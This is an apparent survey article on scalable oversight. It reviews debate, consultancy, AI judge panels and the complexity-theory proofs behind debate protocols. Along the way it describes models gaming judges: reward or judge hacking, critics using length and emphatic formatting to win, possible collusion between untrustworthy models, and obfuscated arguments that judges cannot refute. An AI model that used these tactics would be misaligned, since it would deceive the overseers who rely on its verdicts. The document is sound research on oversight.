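# Multi-agent debate and consensus as tools for AI oversight

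## What multi-agent oversight is and which designs it includes

Multi-agent oversight uses several AI models to check an AI system's work by criticising it, arguing about it or voting on it. It is meant to help an *overseer*, the person or model responsible for deciding whether the output is correct and acceptable, judge work that the overseer cannot fully check alone.

Some AI work is too long for a person to grade quickly, and some is too difficult. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on a Google DeepMind research blog, note that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the computer scientist Julian Michael asked how you supervise a task that you cannot do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano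 and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can still contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice.

A capable model already does some checking of its own. *Reasoning models* write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that these chains often read like an argument among several people. They gave 8,262 problems to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and to DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training. After controlling for length, R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions that the model posed and answered itself, and about 21 points more likely to include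 a shift in perspective. This checking is *implicit*, meaning that the same model both raises and dismisses the objections.

*Explicit* checking divides those jobs among separate models, or separate copies of one model, and puts each proposal, objection and vote in writing. An overseer can then look up whether any model raised a given objection and what the reply was. Explicit checking does not replace the implicit kind. In most of the experiments that follow, each model still reasons privately before it writes a message, and the others read only the message.

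### One flawed report, seven designs

Suppose a health department gives an AI system a large survey and asks whether coffee is good for people. The system returns 900 lines of code and a twenty-page report concluding that coffee drinkers are healthier. But one line of the code counts people who gave up coffee on a doctor's orders as people who never drank it. This puts more sick people among the "non-drinkers", which makes coffee look protective. The report doesn't mention the former drinkers.

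The case is invented, but reports like it do get through review. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four research questions, including one about coffee and health, and told each agent to hold one of two opposing beliefs. The agents reached different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers read a summary about as detailed as a published paper, so they could not see that each agent had tried 100 statistical models and reported one.

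The table shows how seven designs would handle the coffee report. A *judge* is the person or model that gives the verdict. A *weak judge* is less capable at the task than the models it judges.

| Design | Who speaks | What the decider reads | Who decides | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | Nobody | The report | The judge | A correct verdict on the report |
| Consultancy | One model, for one side | The report and its case | The judge | A correct verdict even when the case is for the wrong side |
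| Judged debate | Two models, on opposite sides | The report and both cases | The judge | The judge picks the correct side |
| Proposer-critic debate | The report's author and a critic | The report, the critique and any replies | The judge | The judge accepts sound reports and rejects flawed ones |
| Discussion | Several models, each with its own answer | One another's answers | The models themselves | The final shared answer is correct |
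| Panel | Nobody | The report, each judge separately | Several judges, by vote | The combined verdict is correct |
| Deliberation | The judges | The report and one another's views | The same judges, by vote | The combined verdict is correct |

A single judge has to find the bad line unaided. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71 of them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. The coffee flaw would also look like an omission to someone who read only the report. The judge's access to the underlying work matters as much as its ability. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer with only the text of a paper could not tell whether its experiments were fabricated. Access to the code does not guarantee that a judge will find the problem either.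 *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lists 271 problems in data analyses that human reviewers raised and all four AI reviewers missed. Some required knowledge from outside the code, such as how a stock split distorts a price series. Spotting the coffee flaw likewise requires knowing why people give up coffee.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced *consultancy* as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In this design, one well-informed model argues for a randomly assigned answer that is right only half the time. If assigned "the report is sound", the consultant tries to keep the judge away from the bad line. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the judge ask questions in their version, described in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks its own side.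 This is closer to ordinary life, where the system that wrote the report also defends it.

*Judged debate* adds an opponent. One model argues that the report is sound, and the other argues that it is flawed and can quote the line of code and the survey question about quitting. The judge then has to decide whether the flaw it is shown is real and whether it matters, which is hopefully easier than finding the flaw unaided. Some experiments include an *information asymmetry*, in which the debaters see a source text that the judge does not. Kenton and Siegel's team gave both sides a tool that confirms whether a quotation occurs in the source, so the judge doesn't have to trust the debaters to quote accurately.

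Assigning sides is artificial because one debater always has to defend the wrong one. In *proposer-critic debate*, one model gives an answer and another examines it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, the critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects the answer, so it has a reason to attack the coffee report whether or not anything is wrong with it.

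In a *discussion*, which has no judge, three models would each analyse the survey, read the other two analyses and revise their own. If only one model classifies the former drinkers correctly, the result depends on whether the other two follow its reasoning or it gives way to the majority. Changing an answer towards what most of the others say, whether or not they are correct, is called *conformity*.

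*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a *panel* of smaller models from different developers. Under majority rule, a judge who alone spots the bad line is outvoted. The unanimity rule of *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts a piece of work only if every judge does, so that judge can block the report, but a mistaken judge can just as easily block a sound one. Under either rule, the panel gains little if its members miss the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth roughly two independent votes because of high *error correlation*, the tendency of models to be wrong on the same questions.

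In *deliberation*, the judges discuss the case before deciding. In *ChatEval* (2023), the model referees read one another's assessments and then vote, with no instruction to reach a consensus. The judge who found the line can show it to the others, but they can also talk that judge out of it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a mixed design, in which consultants who disagree work through the disagreement step by step and a weak judge reads the outcome.

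### Two traditions that share the word "debate"

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to *train* honest models. In this zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. A judge who stopped listening before Alice's objection would have missed the passport problem, and one who stopped before Bob's reply would have thought it ruled out Bali. The exchange stays short because it follows a single line of objection and reply and leaves out other considerations, such as beaches and weather.

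The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question, though they also proved how far debate could extend the range of questions an idealised judge can decide. If the claim holds, agents trained against each other should learn that honesty wins. After training, the agent can answer directly, without a debate.

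In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) use existing models, usually three copies of one, without further training. The models answer a question independently, then read one another's answers and revise their own, typically over two rounds. The method requires access only to the models' text output. Its aim is a better answer to the question at hand, and Du and colleagues report improvements on all six of their benchmarks. The copies are not guaranteed to agree in the end, but they nearly always did, and Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made them "agreeable".

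Irving's agents compete in front of a judge, while Du's try to agree without one, so evidence about one method is weak evidence about the other. This is easy to miss because the literature calls both "debate". Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of the term. Their own definition excludes one-way feedback without real discussion. Under that definition, a critic who speaks once and gets no reply, as in the main training experiment of Kenton and colleagues, is arguably not debating.

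### Three uses

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two aims of research on this problem, which are to train models for which honesty is the best strategy and to catch a finished model when it says something false. A third aim is to help people make up their own minds.

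In training, the verdict becomes a reward. In *RLAIF*, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kenton and Janzer's team sample their judge eight times per answer. If six of the eight verdicts favour the author, the author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. At deployment, only the author's first answer is used. People do not grade individual answers, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect them to write the rules of the debate and audit the results. A judge's mistakes are harmful here because training reinforces answers that exploit them. Winning approval this way, instead of by being right, is called *judge hacking*. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly approving an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because a wrong approval reinforces bad reasoning, whereas a wrong rejection only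 withholds a reward.

When several models check outputs in use, the exchange has to run every time, which takes extra computation. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes two products of this type that the company offers. In Critique, one model drafts a research report and a second reviews and improves it. In Council, two models write complete reports and a judge model summarises where they agree and diverge. Models that are already untrustworthy pose a particular problem for this use, since two of them could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would therefore train models by debate first and only then run occasional full debates as a check.

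Council is also an aid to human decisions, because it leaves the conclusion to the reader. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies this use directly by having people judge factual claims about Covid-19 after two models have argued over them. For this purpose, an exchange fails if the person cannot follow it, even if a model judge would have reached the right verdict.

### How the studies keep score

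*Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. When most reports are sound, a judge who approves everything can score higher than one who catches most of the flawed reports. For example, if 90 of 100 reports are sound and 10 are flawed, a judge who approves them all is 90% accurate, while a judge who approves 81 of the sound reports and rejects 8 of the flawed ones is 89% accurate.

*Macro-F1* corrects for this by scoring each kind of verdict separately and averaging the two scores, so that the rare kind counts as much as the common one. For the verdict "flawed", and likewise for "sound",

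$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct "flawed" verdicts}}{\text{all "flawed" verdicts} + \text{all reports that really are flawed}}$$

The careful judge gets an F1 score of 16/27, or 0.59, on flawed reports and 0.94 on sound ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.76. The judge who approves everything gets 0 on flawed reports and 0.95 on sound ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). With $a$ sound reports approved, $b$ flawed ones approved, $c$ sound ones rejected and $d$ flawed ones rejected, it is

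$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The careful judge scores 0.56. The formula would divide by zero for the indiscriminate judge, so its score is set to 0 by convention. Kenton and Janzer's team chose this measure because it captures errors whether the judge is fooled into approving or into rejecting. They treat a drop in the score during training as the sign of hacking.

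The *share of a performance gap recovered* measures how far a method moves performance from a baseline toward a ceiling. In the same experiment, models trained with a lone judge reached 72.63% on held-out mathematics problems, models trained by debate reached 74.74%, and models trained on the true answers reached 77.30%. Debate closed 45% of the 4.67-point gap, a gain of only 2.11 points.

### Better than what?

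A judge can also score highly without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the model chooses to argue. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often. They prefer to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29.

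The evidence has to show that a design gives more accurate or more understandable verdicts than a reasonable alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine the result in advance. Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, as Kenton and colleagues concede of their own comparison. A judge working alone is harder to beat, but the comparison is unfair if the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. For discussion, the natural alternative is a vote. Three models that answer and then revise once produce six answers, and the same compute could produce six independent answers to vote on. A comparison at *matched compute* holds the amount of model output or processing equal in this way.

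Cost can also rise much faster than benefit. Together, all the general-purpose models Litvak tested found 91 of the 100 planted errors. Adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93, but one of those tools cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for the best single model. Litvak did not count the false alarms, which someone would still have to separate from the real errors.

Adding participants also creates problems that a lone judge doesn't face. When Kenton and Janzer's team set no word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer until it won almost every debate, regardless of the answer's merits. Even under the limit, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critiques that used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaw.

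## Proofs about debate before a reliable judge

The mathematical work on debate assumes a judge that answers every small question correctly, however the debaters present it, so bold type and capital letters have no effect. The judge's only weakness is that it can't answer large questions on its own. Researchers then ask which large questions two competing debaters can settle in front of such a judge, and how much work each party has to do. How the results change when the judge makes mistakes is a separate question.

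### The formal model

Alice defends one answer to a yes-or-no question of length $n$, and Bob disputes that answer. A *protocol* is the set of rules for who writes what, in which order, and how the judge turns the result into a verdict.

In the earliest results, the judge is an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning it takes at most some fixed power of $n$ steps. Later results also give it an *oracle*, a black box that answers one small question at a time. The oracle represents human judgment, so each query by the judge takes a person's time. The debaters may query it too, but in practice they would predict the person's answer, which takes no human time.

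A debate protocol is good if the honest debater wins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) splits this into two requirements. *Completeness* means that when Alice's claim is true, an honest Alice wins with high probability against any Bob. *Soundness* means that when her claim is false, an honest Bob wins with high probability against any Alice. If nothing in the protocol is random, the honest debater must win with certainty.

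It isn't obvious that two debaters are necessary, since Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to a very wide range of questions. But Shamir's method requires the whole computation to be written out mathematically, and nobody can write out human judgment that way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box. The corresponding theorem for debate still holds. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), this difference led researchers to add a second debater.

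### Why a short debate can settle a huge question

Irving and colleagues proved that theorem in 2018. A judge alone can answer only questions in P, those that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. If Alice may make one statement, the judge only has to check it, and the range grows to NP, the questions whose "yes" answers come with short, checkable evidence. Bob's reply extends the range again, because Alice now needs a statement that no reply from Bob can refute. Each further round extends the range in the same way.

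When the number of rounds can grow as a power of $n$, every problem in *PSPACE* has a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer using memory polynomial in $n$, even if the computation took exponentially long. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because a textbook result already rewrites every PSPACE problem as an alternation of "there is a move" and "for every reply", which the debaters act out by taking turns.

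Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show why one short path through a huge tree can be enough. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
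|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that one number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against her. She could have moved her lie but not avoided it, because true answers for both halves can't add up to a false total. An honest Alice would have had a true answer at every split, so Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

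The tree has 16 leaves, and the debate reaches one of them after four splits. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the tree has about $10^{30}$ leaves and the debate takes 100 splits. The judge still does some addition and tests one number for primality.

Bob, however, has to know at every split which half contains the lie, and for that he needs the true count. This is easy with 16 numbers, but with $2^{100}$ the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of $2^{50}$ steps, about a quadrillion. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented their complexity results only as analogies and did not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE.

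### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limits, and the 2020 experiments described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) showed how much this matters. In these experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued after that point.

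They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into so many steps that nobody involved can find the faulty one. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built by multiplying two large primes. Suppose that Alice claims it has no prime factors smaller than itself. Bob knows that this is false, because there are quick tests that show a number to be composite without revealing its factors. Alice then splits her claim in two:

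1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Bob has to say which half is wrong, but he can't. If he could do so reliably, he could find a factor by repeating the process about a thousand times, halving the range each time. The security of RSA encryption rests on the assumption that this is infeasible. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Both debaters know her argument is false, but neither can refute it.

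Worse, Alice can make the same complaint about Bob. If he offers a mathematical proof that his test for composite numbers works, she can reply that some step must be wrong, though she can't tell which. The judge now sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake. Every step the judge inspects in Bob's proof will be correct, but so will nearly every step in Alice's argument.

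Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool anyone, since a judge could probably learn that a proof about primality tests is much easier to check than a claim about factors. But they worried because they could build equally slippery arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then repeats the process. After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has accumulated many false but plausible assumptions, and can derive almost anything from them.

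Honest arguments didn't look reassuringly different from dishonest ones. Two that Barnes and Christiano mapped had around 30 steps each with less than half of the tree drawn, and an error in any of many places could have made them fail. At the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

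They concluded that bounded debaters can be trusted when the argument is small enough for them to find a single flaw by going through it, or when it is robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They also thought that many important decisions fit neither case. The later protocols each rely on one of the two.

### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, relies on completeness of the record. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have manageable workloads. A later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), gives the basic protocol in three steps:

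1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, predicting the human answer wherever the instructions call for human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and checks it, asking a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

An honest Alice only has to follow the instructions, and an honest Bob only has to follow them too and stop where her record first differs from his. If the computation has $T$ steps, the honest side needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows. The theorem also covers problems where Alice has to find a solution herself, if she writes down the solution with a full argument for it.

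People don't all give the same answer to a question of judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to an oracle whose answers are random, with a fixed probability for each answer. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. Bob objects, so the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

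This version also assumes that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\delta$. Otherwise, many tiny errors in the estimated probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$, so computations with a large $K$ take many judgments to check even when Alice writes everything down. In the worst case, $K$ is about as large as $T$ and the protocol saves no human judgments.

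The honest side wins this version with probability at least 3/5, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates raises that probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of samples the judge takes is constant but large. With $K = 1$, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed step $192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100$ times, or about 20 million. The theorem establishes that this number stays the same whether the computation has a thousand steps or a billion. The team also verified a variant with different constants in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

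The greater practical obstacle is the length of Alice's record. A model may answer a question quickly by using shortcuts it learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the same reasoning, written in steps a person could judge, might be as long as the training data.

Unfolding only the disputed parts of an argument shortens the record but can allow obfuscated arguments again. Suppose that Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps and that each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full record has a million steps. If Alice writes the 1,000 large steps and explains only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But some of the large steps may now be claims that neither debater can settle. Alice can then fill in 1,000 answers of which one is false, without either debater knowing which.

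### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol lets Bob be unsure. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced it in June in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. The current proof is in a July 2026 revision, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The revision was needed because the original preprint defined a stable argument in a way that led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project, found and repaired the error.

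Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims and never has to locate a mistake.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into $q$ sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they go together.
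4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability with what his new ones imply. If he said 90% before and his new numbers imply 60%, he has contradicted himself, and Alice earns a reward if she had said "too high". If she had said "too low", she pays.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After $d$ levels, a human judgment replaces Bob's new numbers in the comparison.

Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His answer correctly implies that Alice's main claim is certainly false, while giving each sub-claim on its own a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick a sub-claim where Bob is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is off by ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again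 at the next level, he is off by one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gets almost no reward.

The same reply is dangerous when Alice is right. Suppose her claim depends on a hundred true sub-claims. A dishonest Bob says that the main claim is false because exactly one of the sub-claims is false, but that he can't say which. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so Alice again has nothing substantial to attack. To the judge, this looks exactly like an honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument.

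The protocol deals with this by requiring a *stable decomposition*, a way of splitting a claim into sub-claims so that small errors in them do not change the conclusion. Suppose that each sub-answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, with the errors coordinated in the most damaging way possible. The decomposition is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

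A claim that needs all of its hundred sub-claims has $\rho = 100$, while one that rests on the majority of a literature has $\rho = 4$ if two thirds of that literature supports it. The original preprint bounded changes in conditional probabilities (the chance of one sub-claim given the others), but the corrected version bounds changes in each sub-claim's own probability.

The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ at each level. If Bob lies at the start, he must either return to the truth later or face the human judgment at the end. Alice then wins more than she has lost so far, because the stakes have grown. This gives completeness, meaning that if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her decomposition is $\rho$-stable, she earns on average at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful.

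For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every Alice there is a Bob, not much more complex than she is, who holds her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

An Alice who is wrong on half the questions thus gets about half the reward of one who is always right. The term $\eta$ can be as small as one likes, but making it smaller requires a larger Bob. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice has only fragile arguments, the protocol will reject her whether or not she is right, so its mistakes in this case are rejections of correct answers. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending them to a proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

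Together, the two halves imply that when training reaches its goal, Alice answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. Reaching 95% accuracy with $\rho = 4$ and three levels requires that Alice be able to answer her sub-claims on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions, and that her arguments be unstable no more often than that.

The soundness guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it gives Alice a reason to be honest in general but does not ensure that the judge gets any particular question right. The theorem concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then adapts to it. Bob's size grows with $2^{3q}$, which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and over a billion for ten.

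The most awkward limitation is that the proof shows a suitable Bob exists but gives no usable way to find him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. Training would have to find him another way, and a first attempt to train language models under these rules did not produce the behaviour the theorem describes.

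### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these limits. Li, Xun and Chen, who had repaired the earlier theorem, worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Bob can then object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. If the objection holds, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with more important ones more likely to be chosen, and the debate moves on to it. A person judges the final sub-claim.

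The running example is a claim that counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the field has 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has lied about at least 17. Even if Bob has no idea which papers are bad, he can choose one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly better than 1 in 4, of picking one she lied about.

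If Alice had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie would be enough to reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

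The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's argument, a quantity that complexity theorists were already using for other purposes. In this example it is one divided by the chance in the column before it. In general, Bob computes it by giving each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and making the total weight as small as he can:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } B,$$

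where $B$ runs over all the sets of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. For the 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, because any set that changes the result contains at least 17 of them.

To prove that this works, suppose that Alice's main claim is false. Correcting all the sub-claims she lied about would change her conclusion, so the set of those sub-claims is one of the sets $B$ and has weight at least 1. The total weight is $\rho$, so Bob picks one of these lies with probability at least $1/\rho$, whatever Alice does. If he does, the debate continues from a false claim and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After $d$ levels, the person at the bottom is looking at a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$.

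Now suppose that each paper's correctness is itself a question that Alice answers by pointing to 99 further pieces of evidence, and that each of those again rests on 99. At depth three, the tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves. If two thirds support her at every step, a single run of the debate catches a false claim with a chance of at least $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$. This is poor odds for one run, but the runs can be repeated. The chance that a false claim survives $N$ independent runs is at most $(63/64)^N$, so 99% confidence requires

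$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(63/64)} \approx 292.4,$$

or 293 runs. Each ends in one human judgment, so 293 judgments replace nearly a million. At 50 papers out of 99, the chance per run would drop to 1 in 125,000, which is why the rules make Alice lose for offering such an argument. An honest Alice with robust evidence wins every run, so a single loss is enough to convict her, as long as the judge never errs.

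On the same tree, the 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, would need only one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 leaves for Bob to go through. In the protocol described here, she answers 99 sub-claims on each of three levels, or 297 per run. That makes about 87,000 answers over 293 runs, which is less work for the machines, but the human has more to do.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways that matter for training. Their guarantee is *worst-case*, meaning it holds for each individual question, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob's sampling rule depends only on the structure of the argument, so he doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. They expect this kind of target to be much more stable to train towards.

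As Barnes and Christiano anticipated, Alice still needs to know the answers to all of her sub-claims and to have a robust way of dividing up the question. Debate still cannot establish a true claim if nobody can find such a division.

### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

One might hope for better rules that also handle fragile arguments. Li and colleagues prove that there are none, so long as human judgment is a black box. Suppose that every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and that the leaves ask different questions. Any checker that reaches the right verdict with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ must then ask for at least

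$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

human judgments. This holds even if Bob is honest and works together with the judge, and even if both can see the entire tree. With $\rho = 4$, three levels and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63. The protocol's 293 is within a factor of five of it.

The proof works by placing the flaw where the checker seldom looks. A checker limited to $m$ questions can only rarely examine most of a sensitive tree. Changing a certain set of answers in that rarely examined part would reverse the conclusion, but the checker looks at any of them with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. It therefore behaves almost identically whether the claim is true or false.

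The way around this would be to know something about how human judgment works internally. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle were a low-degree polynomial, a highly regular kind of formula, one query would be enough, and a single prover could convince the judge without an opponent. A database can be put into this form, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgment could be, since one would essentially have to read the code that produces the judgment.

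Chen and colleagues also have single-prover protocols for a black-box oracle, and these again require robustness. If changing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers cannot alter the result, the judge in their most efficient protocol needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries. They regard these protocols as safer than debate, which needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. But their prover has to fix the whole computation in advance, while Alice can divide up her claims as the debate proceeds, so neither approach replaces the other. Both need robust arguments, which suggests that the restriction comes from treating the person as a black box rather than from a defect in the rules of debate.

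### How little of a debate the judge has to read

Human judgments are one cost of a debate, and reading is another. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, defined the *debate query complexity* of a problem $f$, written $\text{DQC}(f)$. It is the smallest number of bits, taken from the question and the debate transcript together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. The debaters may write as much as they like. The main theorem is

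$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \text{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the computation use a fixed piece of advice of polynomial length for each question length. By the theorem, the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those that debate can decide with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. So if debate can decide a problem efficiently, it can do so with the judge reading very few bits.

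The method resembles the three-step protocol of doubly-efficient debate. It represents the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob writes down the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then looks up the gate's value and its two inputs. In a circuit with $s$ gates, each gate number takes $\log_2 s$ bits, so the judge reads $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a problem in PSPACE, the circuit computes the judge's verdict on a full-length debate, so Alice simulates the judge's work and the real judge checks a single gate of it.

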